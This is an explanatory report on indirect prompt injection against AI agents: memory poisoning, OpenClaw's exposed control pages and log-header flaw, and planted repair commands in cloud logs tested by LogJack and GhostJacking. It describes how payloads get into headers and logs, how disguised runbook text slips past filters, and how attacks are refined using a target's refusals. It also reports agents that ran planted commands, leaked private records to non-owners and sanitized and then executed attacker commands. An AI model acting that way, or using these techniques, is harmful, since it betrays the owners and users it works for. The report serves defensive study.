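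On every model, memories that would lead an agent to send private data to an outsider were among the hardest action goals to inject. But once planted, they had the highest usage rate of any category, from 44% on Sonnet 4.6 to 67% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents also adopted the planted goal far more often in server administration tests (27 of 30) than in social media tests (5 of 54).

"Usage" is defined broadly. In the action tests, a judge model counted a success if the agent carried out the planted goal, attempted it, claimed to have done it, or asked for details it needed to continue. The researchers checked 80 of these verdicts and found two errors, both failures counted as successes. In the behaviour tests, the judge rated influence from 1 to 4, and anything above 1 counted, including a single mild cue. With GPT-5.4, 21% of the 200 conversations showed some influence and 16% strong influence.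 For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shares were 45.5% and 38%. The judge's agreement with human raters on this scale was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

### Multiplying the stages

On related action tasks, multiplying the three rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives 0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.673, so about two in three attempts would succeed from start to finish. For Sonnet 4.6, the result is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.037, or roughly one in 27. Nearly all of the gap between 67% and 4% comes from the first stage, although the models' usage rates also differ by 20 points.

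In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the stages together, carrying forward only the memories that a poisoned document had actually planted. This table compares the results with the products of the separate rates, for action goals and related tasks:

| Model | Injection | Retrieval | Usage | Product | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 78.9% | 63.0% |
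| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67.3% | Not reported |

The product is within about five percentage points of the measured rate for four of the five models that have both. GPT-5.4 is the exception, mainly because the payload in the appendix succeeded on only 81% of these goals, compared with 97% in the main experiment. The researchers give no clear reason for that difference. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be off by a similar amount, and the appendix provides no way to confirm the estimate.

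Sonnet's 3.0% comes from 100 attempts, three of which planted a memory. The agent retrieved and used all three, but three cases are far too few to conclude that it always acts on a poisoned memory. The 3.0% is close to the 3.7% from the separate stages, and at either rate an attack of this kind on Sonnet 4.6 rarely succeeds.

The models rank differently on behaviour goals than on action goals. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false memory but often disregarded it later, while Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer and relied on them more. Sonnet 4.6 had the best record on action goals but was easier to influence in related conversations than GPT-5.4, with an end-to-end rate of 52% compared with 41%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 73.9%.

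For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rate was 0–1% on behaviour goals and 0–5% on action goals. Some assistants put every stored memory into the input, and Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does this. With that setup, agents acted on the planted goal in up to 11% of unrelated tasks.

Systems that search memory by embedding retrieved the poisoned action memories for almost every request, related or not, even when they fetched only 5 of the 40 to 60 stored memories. Based on this, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate an end-to-end rate of up to 27.5% on unrelated tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took the usage rate for that estimate from 12 runs in which GPT-OSS-20B had already judged the memory relevant, and the agent used it in five of them. When every memory was in the input, the end-to-end rate for Gemini was 7%, which is a better guide.

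### Tests on the live products

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' own websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 tests. Sonnet's result looks hard to reconcile with its low rates in the simulation.

The way the researchers chose the 25 cases explains this result. To check that the simulation was realistic, they tested each model only with attacks that had already worked on it there, and they expected a rate close to 100%. The result shows that attacks that succeed on Sonnet 4.6 in the simulation carry over to the real product, but not how often a new attack would succeed there. The sample also reflects Sonnet's strengths, with 19 behaviour goals and 6 action goals, compared with 13 and 12 for each of the other three models.

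Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of behaviour goals in the simulation, and 18 of 19 carried over to the live site, which suggests a rate of at least roughly 61% there. For action goals, all six carried over, which suggests a rate of about 6.5%. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers did not test attacks that failed in the simulation, and some of those might work on the real product.

Kimi-K2.6 saved the false memory in 22 of 25 live tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16 of 25. These results appear only in the appendix. In some runs Gemini replied that it could not form memories, although the feature was on. In others it replied that it had saved one, but the researchers found nothing in its memory list.

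### Instructions and markers against memory writes

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the text the model reads:

- Prompt hardening adds a few lines to the system prompt telling the model not to save memories on the strength of outside content.
- Optimised hardening uses GEPA, a method in which one model studies where such instructions failed and keeps rewriting them.
- Spotlighting puts markers around the document and adds a reminder that the marked text is untrusted.
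- The combined defence uses spotlighting and the simple hardening text together.

They attacked each defence with the original payload and with one adapted by rerunning the automated search with a defence in place. Each cell gives the injection rate on behaviour goals for the original payload, then for the adapted one.

| Model | No defence (original payload only) | Hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Combined |
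|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
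| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

A few extra lines in the system prompt stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but almost none on the GPT models. No single defence brought the attack success rate close to zero on all six models against both payloads, so developers would have to test a defence on the model they use. The pattern for action goals was similar, with lower rates.

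Optimised hardening worked much less well against the adapted payload than against the original. The rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6 and from 0.4% to 25.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (21.8% in the paper's text). GEPA had refined the instructions against the original payload, and the final text describes that payload's structure in some detail. The low rates therefore partly reflect tuning to that specific attack. The adapted payload phrases the request differently, and Kimi-K2.6 mostly failed to recognise it.

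The adapted payload did worse than the original in several cells, including spotlighting on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers tuned it on a small stand-in model against marked documents, not against each defence on each target. An attacker with access to the real product could tune it further, so the figures in the table aren't an upper limit.

How well spotlighting works also depends on where the payload sits. In the main tests, the payload came at the end of the document. In a smaller test with spotlighting on, the researchers varied the position of an adapted payload. Kimi-K2.6's injection rate on behaviour goals was 3% with the payload at the end and between 53% and 61% at three positions inside the document. GPT-5.5 stayed at 8% or below in every position. The low spotlighting rates for Kimi-K2.6 in the table are therefore not good evidence that spotlighting protects it.

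To see whether the defences interfered with ordinary use, the researchers sent each model 70 direct requests to remember something. With either form of hardening, the models called the memory tool almost every time, and the saved text matched the request in 95.1% of cases. The researchers did not run this test on spotlighting or the combined defence because the requests included no document to mark. They also did not test requests to remember details from a shared document, such as the dates in a letter, where a rule against saving outside content seems most likely to cause trouble.

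### Scanning documents first

A different approach is to have a separate model read the document before the assistant does. Pulipaka and colleagues asked such a scanner to quote the beginning and end of any payload, so that software could cut out only that text. They tested five open models on 20 kinds of payload, half aimed at memory and half general.

Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, detected at least 99.9% of payloads and located 95.5–98.5% of them correctly. GPT-OSS-20B detected at least 93.8% but located only 64–75%, so a scanner like it can warn about a document but often can't remove the payload. None of the five models flagged a harmless document.

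These results look far better than PromptArmor's against GhostWriter's politely worded emails, but the payloads probably explain much of the difference. The scanner's test set consisted of conspicuous commands in conspicuous wrappers, and nobody adapted them to get past it. The scanner is instructed to look for text addressed to an assistant, and an email announcing a new colleague contains none.

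The wording experiment suggests that this gap matters less when the model saves memories with its own tool. Payloads that only mentioned a false fact in passing succeeded in 0–13% of tests, so an attacker usually has to explicitly ask the model to save the fact, and a scanner can find that request. Attackers don't need the request in systems that store almost everything they read, so this kind of scanner would be much less useful there.

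Pulipaka and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect the attack from the internal activations of six open models, using 125 development documents with and without a payload. Each model's best classifiers ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 90% of the time. The method requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers trained and tested it on their own style of payload.

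The experiments did not test whether users would notice a false memory and delete it. Users may have a chance to, because the payload asks for confirmation and Sonnet 4.6 often began its reply by announcing that it had saved something. The experiments also did not test a check on where a request came from. The payload works by sounding like the user, but the application can identify which text came from an uploaded file. It could ask the user to confirm any memory saved while such a file is open, even if the file's text has convinced the model.

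## OpenClaw: commands sent by chat and text planted in logs

Pulipaka and colleagues modelled their action tests on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord and runs tools on its owner's computer. The software engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, and it became OpenClaw two days later.

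A program called the gateway connects the apps to the language model. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway gathers the chat history, the agent's skills (instruction files for particular jobs) and the permitted tools, then calls the model. The model can then run programs on the host machine. The gateway also serves a web page, the control interface, where the owner can chat with the agent and see its settings. It keeps a log that the agent can read when something goes wrong. In early 2026, researchers found that outsiders could reach the model through the chat and the log.

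### Strangers in the owner's place

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated the first problem in case AML.CS0048, dated 25 January. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found hundreds of these pages on the public internet. Several revealed a configuration file with unencrypted keys for services such as Slack and Telegram.

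He could also send the agent messages. According to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, he asked it to print the file containing its system prompt, and it did. MITRE reports that he then used the agent's skills through the chat to gain root access (full administrative control) inside the container where the agent ran.

As with prefilled links, an outsider's words arrived in the user turn, and the model followed them as user instructions. The outsider didn't need to trick the model, because the failure was in deciding who could send messages as the user.

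Tenable traces the bypass to OpenClaw's gateway, which let connections from its own machine skip the login. Many people run such software behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside traffic and passes it on. If the proxy is on the same machine as the gateway, a stranger's connection can look local and get in without a login.

It is unclear how many instances accepted a stranger's commands. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, but most still required a token, which serves as a password. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* reports O'Reilly's warning that an intruder could download months of an unprotected owner's private messages, impersonate the owner and manipulate what the owner sees.

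### Checking who sent a message

On messaging apps, OpenClaw relies on an allowlist of approved senders. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes 13 advisories (public notices of security flaws) in which the software checked senders by a name anyone could change.

Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so if an owner had approved "alice", a stranger could rename himself alice and give the agent orders. On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can then claim. The developers had an automated test confirming that an approved username was enough to get in. They fixed the flaw by accepting only permanent numeric IDs and changed the test to expect usernames to be rejected.

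Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated mistake to developers writing a separate connection for each of 15 platforms. They argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

OpenClaw agents can send messages to each other's sessions, and GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) reports that the software stored these messages in the user role with no record of their origin. A payload that had taken over one agent could reach a second agent and look like an order from that agent's owner. The developers kept these messages in the user role because model providers expect it, but added a label for the source. OpenClaw now uses the label to mark such messages for the model and to keep them out of the memory it builds from the user's own words.

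GCVE's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026), published in June, describes another identity flaw. In versions before 2026.5.18, a program on the same machine could forge the headers that a trusted proxy uses to identify the owner.

A reliable sender ID helps only if the system limits what each sender can do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and a command line, and let 20 researchers test them for two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and shared Discord servers with people who were not their owners. They complied with most of the non-owners' requests, including requests to run commands and transfer files. One agent gave a non-owner 124 email records after he claimed to be short of time. Another refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, then disclosed it when asked for the whole message.

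The researchers also tried impersonating an owner by copying his display name. The agent detected the impostor from the user ID in the channel where it already knew the owner, but accepted the impostor in a new channel. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur, so their study provides no execution rate. Their results suggest that the software should decide which tools a non-owner's message can trigger, since the models enforced this poorly.

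### Text from a failed connection

Exploiting the second problem required no approved account or token. The security company Eye Security had installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac Mini and was having the agent read its own log to find mistakes in its setup. The company's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes thousands of warnings in that log, some containing text from outside clients.

The text came from requests to open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages. Such a request includes headers, labelled fields that the client fills in. The "Origin" header gives the website the request comes from and "User-Agent" names the client's software, but a client can write anything in either. In versions before 2026.2.13, if the connection closed before setup was complete, OpenClaw wrote both headers to its log without cleaning them or limiting their length.

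Eye Security confirmed that an outsider could get almost 14,800 characters of text into the log, enough for more than 2,000 words of English. The log recorded text from failed connections, so requiring a token to chat did not stop strangers from adding text to it. Proxies such as nginx limit header size by default, so owners who used one were probably exposed only to shorter payloads.

The text then has to stay in the log until the agent reads it. OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder, and Eye Security does not report how long an entry lasts there, but an attacker could send the request again.

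The third step depends mostly on the owner. In the scenario Eye Security considers realistic, the owner asks OpenClaw to help with a fault, and the agent opens the log. Nobody would have to ask if the owner had added log checks to the agent's routine checklist, which OpenClaw prompts it to work through every 30 minutes by default. When Eye Security asked for debugging help in a sandbox, the agent read the payload.

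The attack failed at the fourth step. The payload imitated the log's format so that the planted instructions would look like part of a separate record. The agent warned of a possible prompt injection and did not follow the instructions. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) credits OpenClaw's "guardrails" with detecting the attempt. The warning appeared in the agent's chat reply, so the model may have recognised the payload without a separate filter.

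### Storage success and execution rate

Eye Security did not measure how often the agent would act on text planted in its log. Its researchers write that they could not "reliably" trigger harmful behaviour, but they do not give the number of attempts or name the model. Even if all of ten attempts had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the execution rate would run from 0% to about 28%.

A refusal in one setup is also weak evidence about how others will behave. MITRE describes a February demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, in which a malicious web page imitated OpenClaw's control markers and got the model to run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. MITRE doesn't report a success rate for this attack either, but the demonstration shows that OpenClaw agents sometimes act on text from outsiders.

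An attack can have a high storage rate and still rarely succeed. In an invented example, an attacker plants text in the logs of 20,000 reachable instances, and all of them store it. If 5% of the owners ask the agent for debugging help while the entry is still there, and the agent obeys the text in 2% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 20 machines, or 0.1% of the total. An attacker might still be satisfied with that, because sending the requests takes almost no resources. A real estimate would need measurements of how often owners ask for such help and how often the agent then obeys, and the published measurements of agents obeying text in logs come from other systems.

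### The advisory and the fix

OpenClaw's maintainers published an advisory on 17 February, after releasing the fix. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the text as *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026). The maintainers describe the flaw as primarily an indirect prompt injection risk that depends on how the logs are later used. They consider the impact limited for owners who do not feed logs to a language model or other automation.

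GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.1 out of 10, and classes it as improper cleaning of text written to logs, the same weakness behind ordinary log injection. The score is based on an attack that is hard to carry out, needs the user to do something, and has a small effect on data integrity. It includes no loss of confidential information, although Eye Security lists data disclosure as a possible result. The score is reasonable for the logging flaw alone, but it understates the risk to an owner whose agent can read private email and reads its own logs.

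Since version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw removes control and formatting characters from the headers and limits their length before logging them. This makes it harder to forge a boundary between records and leaves little room for long instructions. However, a short sentence in plain English could still reach the log, and GhostWriter's polite emails worked without any special formatting.

The maintainers also advise owners to treat logs as untrusted when an AI system helps with debugging, and never to automatically run instructions found in them. Eye Security recommends that developers avoid giving agents raw logs that contain outsiders' text. That would deal with the third step for every field in the log, whereas the February fix covers only the headers from failed connections. Checking the sender's identity would not help, since the owner is the one asking for help.

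### Where the flaw fits among OpenClaw's advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues first sorted 190 OpenClaw advisories, collected in February, by the part of the system that each one affects, and extended the count to 470 by 15 April:

| Part of the system | February, of 190 | April, of 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging apps | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
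| Text that reaches the model's input | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |

The study does not discuss the WebSocket log flaw by name. The faulty code is in the gateway, but the harm occurs in the model's input, so the flaw could belong in the first or third row. The 13 flaws in sender checks are among the 35 listed for messaging apps in the February column.

The third row is small, but these counts cover reported flaws and do not measure how often anyone exploited them. An attack through the model's input can also get past protections elsewhere. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the software that checks commands receives only an ordinary tool call, with no sign that an attacker's text prompted it.

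The closest match they describe is a flaw that copied log headers from Sentry, an error-monitoring service, directly into the model's input. Other flaws put outside text in the system prompt without going through a log. The text came from descriptive information about Slack channels in OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), and from the name of the folder in which OpenClaw runs in OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026). The folder flaw scored 8.6, which is high, though on a newer version of the scale. An attacker would have to get OpenClaw to run in a folder with a malicious name, but the agent would then receive the text without anyone asking it to read a log.

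Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs in OpenClaw* (2026) appeared on 4 May under a new advisory number. It names the same source file and trigger as the February advisory, so it appears to be a second listing of the flaw the maintainers had already fixed.

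## Commands planted in cloud logs and run by debugging agents

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often eight models obeyed commands planted in logs, which Eye Security's test of OpenClaw did not show. The models acted as debugging agents, which read cloud service logs to find the cause of a fault and can run commands to repair it. Shah works for Amazon, whose cloud logs the benchmark uses, but did the study independently.

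### From a failed request to a repair command

Suppose the kitchen-equipment shop runs its website on rented cloud servers. The order page expects a number, but a visitor types a paragraph of text. The program fails and logs an error along with the input. The visitor has written that the page lacks permission to read orders, and that the standard procedure, cited by an official-looking number, is to run a command that gives the program much broader access. Later an engineer asks the debugging agent why the order page keeps failing. The agent searches the log, finds the error next to the visitor's explanation and remedy, and runs the command.

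The attacker needs no rights in the shop's cloud, and form fields are not the only way in. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud logs also record file names, request parameters and User-Agent headers, all of which an outsider can choose. Shah also lists the output of malicious software packages and replies from outside services as ways in. *Read Between The Logs* (2025), a conference talk, described the problem in a commercial product, Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, which read prompts planted in a victim's logs.

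Shah put the payloads directly into the logs, so the LogJack rates apply only once a payload is there. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues also tested getting payloads into the logs, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). Their tool explores a website and sends malformed requests to every page it finds, with the payload in each field it can change. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 log entries or other records containing the payload. A test hotel-booking site was harder to poison because the only outside text it recorded was the web address of each request, and web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, which garbled the payload.

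### The test logs and the intercepted commands

LogJack has 42 test logs, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are benign controls. Shah set them up as real resources in Amazon's cloud, with realistic text around each payload:

| Type of log | Attacks | Attacks that try to run the attacker's own code | Benign controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch, Amazon's general log service | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Error reports kept in SSM Parameter Store, a store for settings | 6 | 1 | 2 |
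| Output of automated software builds | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| CloudTrail, the record of actions in a cloud account | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logs from Lambda, which runs small programs on demand | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The other attacks try to widen access rights, copy data out, change settings or create new resources. Some payloads are openly labelled as a system override. Others are disguised as ordinary operations text that cites an invented runbook (a team's written repair procedure). A third kind splits the command over several lines or hides it in structured data. The controls contain realistic errors and no attack. Some controls are reports of resolved incidents that include the steps staff took, to test whether a model runs old commands again.

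Each agent had three tools for reading logs and settings and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. It compared each command with a list of patterns for dangerous actions, such as changing access rights, piping a downloaded script into the command line or reading credentials. A conversation could last up to eight turns but ended at the first dangerous command, because the agent's later steps would have depended on how the software responded to the interception.

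Shah wrote three system prompts:

- The active prompt describes a debugging assistant that can run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- The passive prompt adds that the assistant should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
- The encouraged prompt requires the assistant to use its tools and to apply a fix directly once it has identified one.

Each model received each log five times under each prompt, giving 160 attack runs and 50 control runs per model and prompt. The models ran with a setting that lets their output vary between runs.

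### Planted commands and other dangerous commands

Shah reports two rates. The hijack rate is the share of attack runs in which the agent's first dangerous command was the planted one, word for word. The influence rate is the share of attack runs in which the agent issued any dangerous command. These correspond to the narrow and middle counts in the refund example. The table shows the results under the active prompt, with the control runs added:

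| Model | Hijack rate (95% interval) | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on benign logs | Attack runs in which the model detected the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2%) | 99.4% | 44% | 0 of 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7%) | 88.1% | 2% | 10 of 160 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4%) | 62.5% | 2% | 15 of 160 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9–41.0%) | 41.2% | 0% | 14 of 160 |
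| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4–22.2%) | 57.5% | 4% | 16 of 160 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3–17.9%) | 42.5% | 0% | 34 of 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2%) | 15.6% | 18% | 128 of 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3%) | 19.4% | 0% | 115 of 160 |

Devstral ran the exact planted command in about one in six runs but some dangerous command in more than half, so the hijack rate alone makes it look much safer than it was.

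Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of the benign control logs, so much of its near-perfect influence rate comes from a habit of running whatever repair seems to fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's influence rate exceeds its control rate by 86 percentage points, the largest gap of any model. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack runs and 18% of benign ones, so its influence rate shows no effect of the attack. Its hijack rate shows that the attack did change which commands it issued, since 14 of the 25 attack runs with a dangerous command contained the attacker's command verbatim.

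Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern. It never ran a planted command verbatim, but it issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack runs and in none of the 50 control runs. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that the model devised itself under the influence of the planted text. That may be right, but the controls are separate logs about other faults, and the faults in the attack logs may simply call for more drastic repairs. Running the same 32 logs with only the planted remedy removed would distinguish the two explanations.

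A dangerous command also does not always help the attacker. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, describes a run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the framing of a planted instruction while preparing a database change. A judge model labelled the run compromised, but a check of the results found no altered credentials or leaked file. Counts of influence include such runs.

Each conversation stopped at the first dangerous command. This could have lowered the hijack rate, because an agent that first ran a dangerous command of its own could not go on to run the planted one. Shah also cites the early stopping as the reason the influence rate is a lower bound, but it could not have lowered that rate, because any run stopped this way had already been counted.

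### Telling the agent not to execute

The passive prompt cut hijack rates to zero for four of the eight models and to under 2% for three more, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran the planted command in 30.0% of runs (interval 23.0–37.7%). With this prompt, Llama issued no dangerous commands on the benign logs, so it generally obeyed the ban and broke it when a log supplied a ready-made fix.

The six attacks that try to run the attacker's own code show the effect of all three prompts, in runs out of 30:

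| Model | Active | Passive | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Encouraging the agent to apply fixes raised the count for most models, but Llama's fell from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the drop.

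The passive prompt works partly because it does not ask the model to judge the log. An instruction to ignore untrusted data did worse in field tests. The security company Tenet planted false error reports in Sentry, the error-monitoring service, and had coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex read them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attack worked 85% of the time, and agents ran the payload even with that instruction in their prompts. To follow it, the model must first recognise which text is untrusted, and a good payload looks like part of a normal error report. A ban on all fixes applies whoever wrote them, but it also prevents automatic repair, which is the reason many companies would want such an agent.

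### Detecting an attack and acting anyway

Both Claude models recognised most of the attacks. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are distinct abilities, because Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 115 of 160 runs and issued dangerous commands in 31. But those 31 runs could all be among the 45 in which Sonnet detected nothing. Similarly, Opus detected the injection in 128 runs, and the 25 in which it issued dangerous commands could all be among the other 32. The paper also does not define what counted as detection.

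One observation does show a model acting on an attack it had noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed the most blatant part, the web address where the command would have sent data. It then ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a live system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". The model apparently treated only the address as a problem, although the whole command came from the attacker. An attacker could exploit this by including something conspicuous for the model to remove. Shah does not report how often this happened.

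A word-for-word check would not count such a run as a hijack, because the command had changed. The warning might also reassure someone reading the agent's reply, so that they overlook the change that followed it.

Some models detected or missed a payload depending on its wording. GPT-4o resisted an obvious payload in all five runs but obeyed a disguised one, which cited an invented procedure number, in all five. Devstral explained one of its commands by stating that the logs documented the resolution, then widened the access rights as the payload directed. In the benchmark's scenario, the engineer has told the agent to look for an answer in the logs.

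### 32 payloads, five times each

Sonnet's hijack rate of 0% has an upper bound of 2.3%, which Shah calculates with a standard method for confidence intervals, the Clopper–Pearson formula. When none of *n* independent runs succeeds, the formula reduces to:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

This is the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. For *n* = 160, that rate is 2.3%.

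The 160 runs, however, are 32 payloads repeated five times. Shah's examples suggest that repeats of one payload often come out the same way, which would mean they are not independent. GPT-4o, for instance, scored zero out of five on one payload and five out of five on another. If all five repeats always agreed, the last four would add no information about how the model would respond to a new payload, so *n* would be 32 and the upper bound 10.9%.

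The truth probably lies in between. Statisticians estimate an effective number of runs for repeated measurements like these:

effective runs = 160 / (1 + 4*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between repeats of the same payload, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always identical). With *r* = 0.5, the 160 runs are equivalent to about 53 independent runs, and the upper bound is about 7%. *r* can't be estimated from Sonnet's results, because all 160 runs had the same outcome.

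The other intervals in the table are too narrow for the same reason. If repeated runs on the same log always gave the same result, GPT-4o's interval would run from about 35% to 70% instead of 44.5% to 60.4%. Llama and Sonnet would still be far apart, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is much less certain. The control rates are even less certain because each comes from only ten logs. Opus's 18%, for example, could come from running a dangerous command nearly every time on two of the ten logs and never on the other eight.

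Shah also wrote all the payloads by hand, drawing on experience with cloud operations, and used the same ones on every model. So even a bound of 11% applies only to similar payloads sent by an attacker who does not adapt them.

### Payloads adapted to the target

In August 2026 Tenet presented the GhostJacking attack at the DEF CON security conference. One target was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that had a hijack rate of zero in LogJack. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate.

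The attacker sends a website a request that the firewall of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many sites, is certain to block. The firewall logs the request, including its User-Agent header, where the attacker has put a payload that imitates a security scanner's finding about the site's DNS records. These records direct visitors and email to the right servers. When an engineer asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent changes the records to fix the supposed problem, and traffic can then go to the attacker's domain. OpenClaw's log flaw also stored text from a failed connection, but in this attack the payload is logged because the firewall blocks the request.

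SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* helps explain the difference from LogJack. Tenet had one AI agent refine the attack against another. Each time the target refused, the attacking agent used the wording of the refusal to help write a version the target would accept. Shah's payloads never changed in response to a refusal. Claude Code also gives the model a different system prompt and different tools from Shah's test software, and Tenet counted any attack that worked, without requiring one exact command.

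Tenet's figure is much less well documented. "9 times out of 10" may refer to ten attempts, which would give a 95% interval from about 56% to nearly 100%. Tenet also sells protection against rogue agents and ran the test in its own lab. Even so, a handful of successes against Sonnet 4.6 show that LogJack's result of zero does not hold for an attacker who can keep trying.

Pasquini and colleagues also fitted payloads to their targets. Each payload gives a plausible cause for the fault and then a remedy, and includes details an outsider can find by scanning the site, such as the web server's version. The attacker's goal was to make the agent install software from a malicious source, go back to a version with known flaws or weaken a security setting. Across three test applications, two kinds of agent and two models, the attack succeeded in 90% of 180 runs (36 configurations, each repeated five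 times). The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. A judge model counted a success when the agent's proposed or executed remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts and found no errors.

In the easiest of these settings, they replaced their payloads with ten standard prompt-injection phrases followed by the same malicious remedy. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts. GPT-4o's 52.5% in LogJack falls between the success rates for the original payloads and the standard phrases. This fits a mixture of obvious and disguised payloads, though different scoring rules also contribute to the gap.

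Nobody appears to have published LogJack results for models released since April 2026. Sehwag and colleagues found that payloads in ordinary tool output, which is how a log reaches an agent, almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.7. But those payloads were unrelated to the user's task, whereas a planted repair looks like the fix the user asked for. Newer models may well resist Shah's 32 payloads better and still be vulnerable to adapted ones.

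### Filters and log format

Shah also passed every log the agents read through four guardrails, which recorded their verdicts but blocked nothing. Amazon Bedrock's guardrail does not inspect tool results. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attacks, the one that openly announced a system override. Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier caught one attack and wrongly flagged one control.

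According to Shah, all the guardrails detected the same payloads when the log around them was removed. He attributes this to companies training the filters on phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions. In his account, timestamps, error levels and service names make a command look like routine operations text, so the filter rates it as harmless. He calls this contextual camouflage. The paper gives no counts for the payloads alone. Removing the log also makes the text much shorter, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of length.

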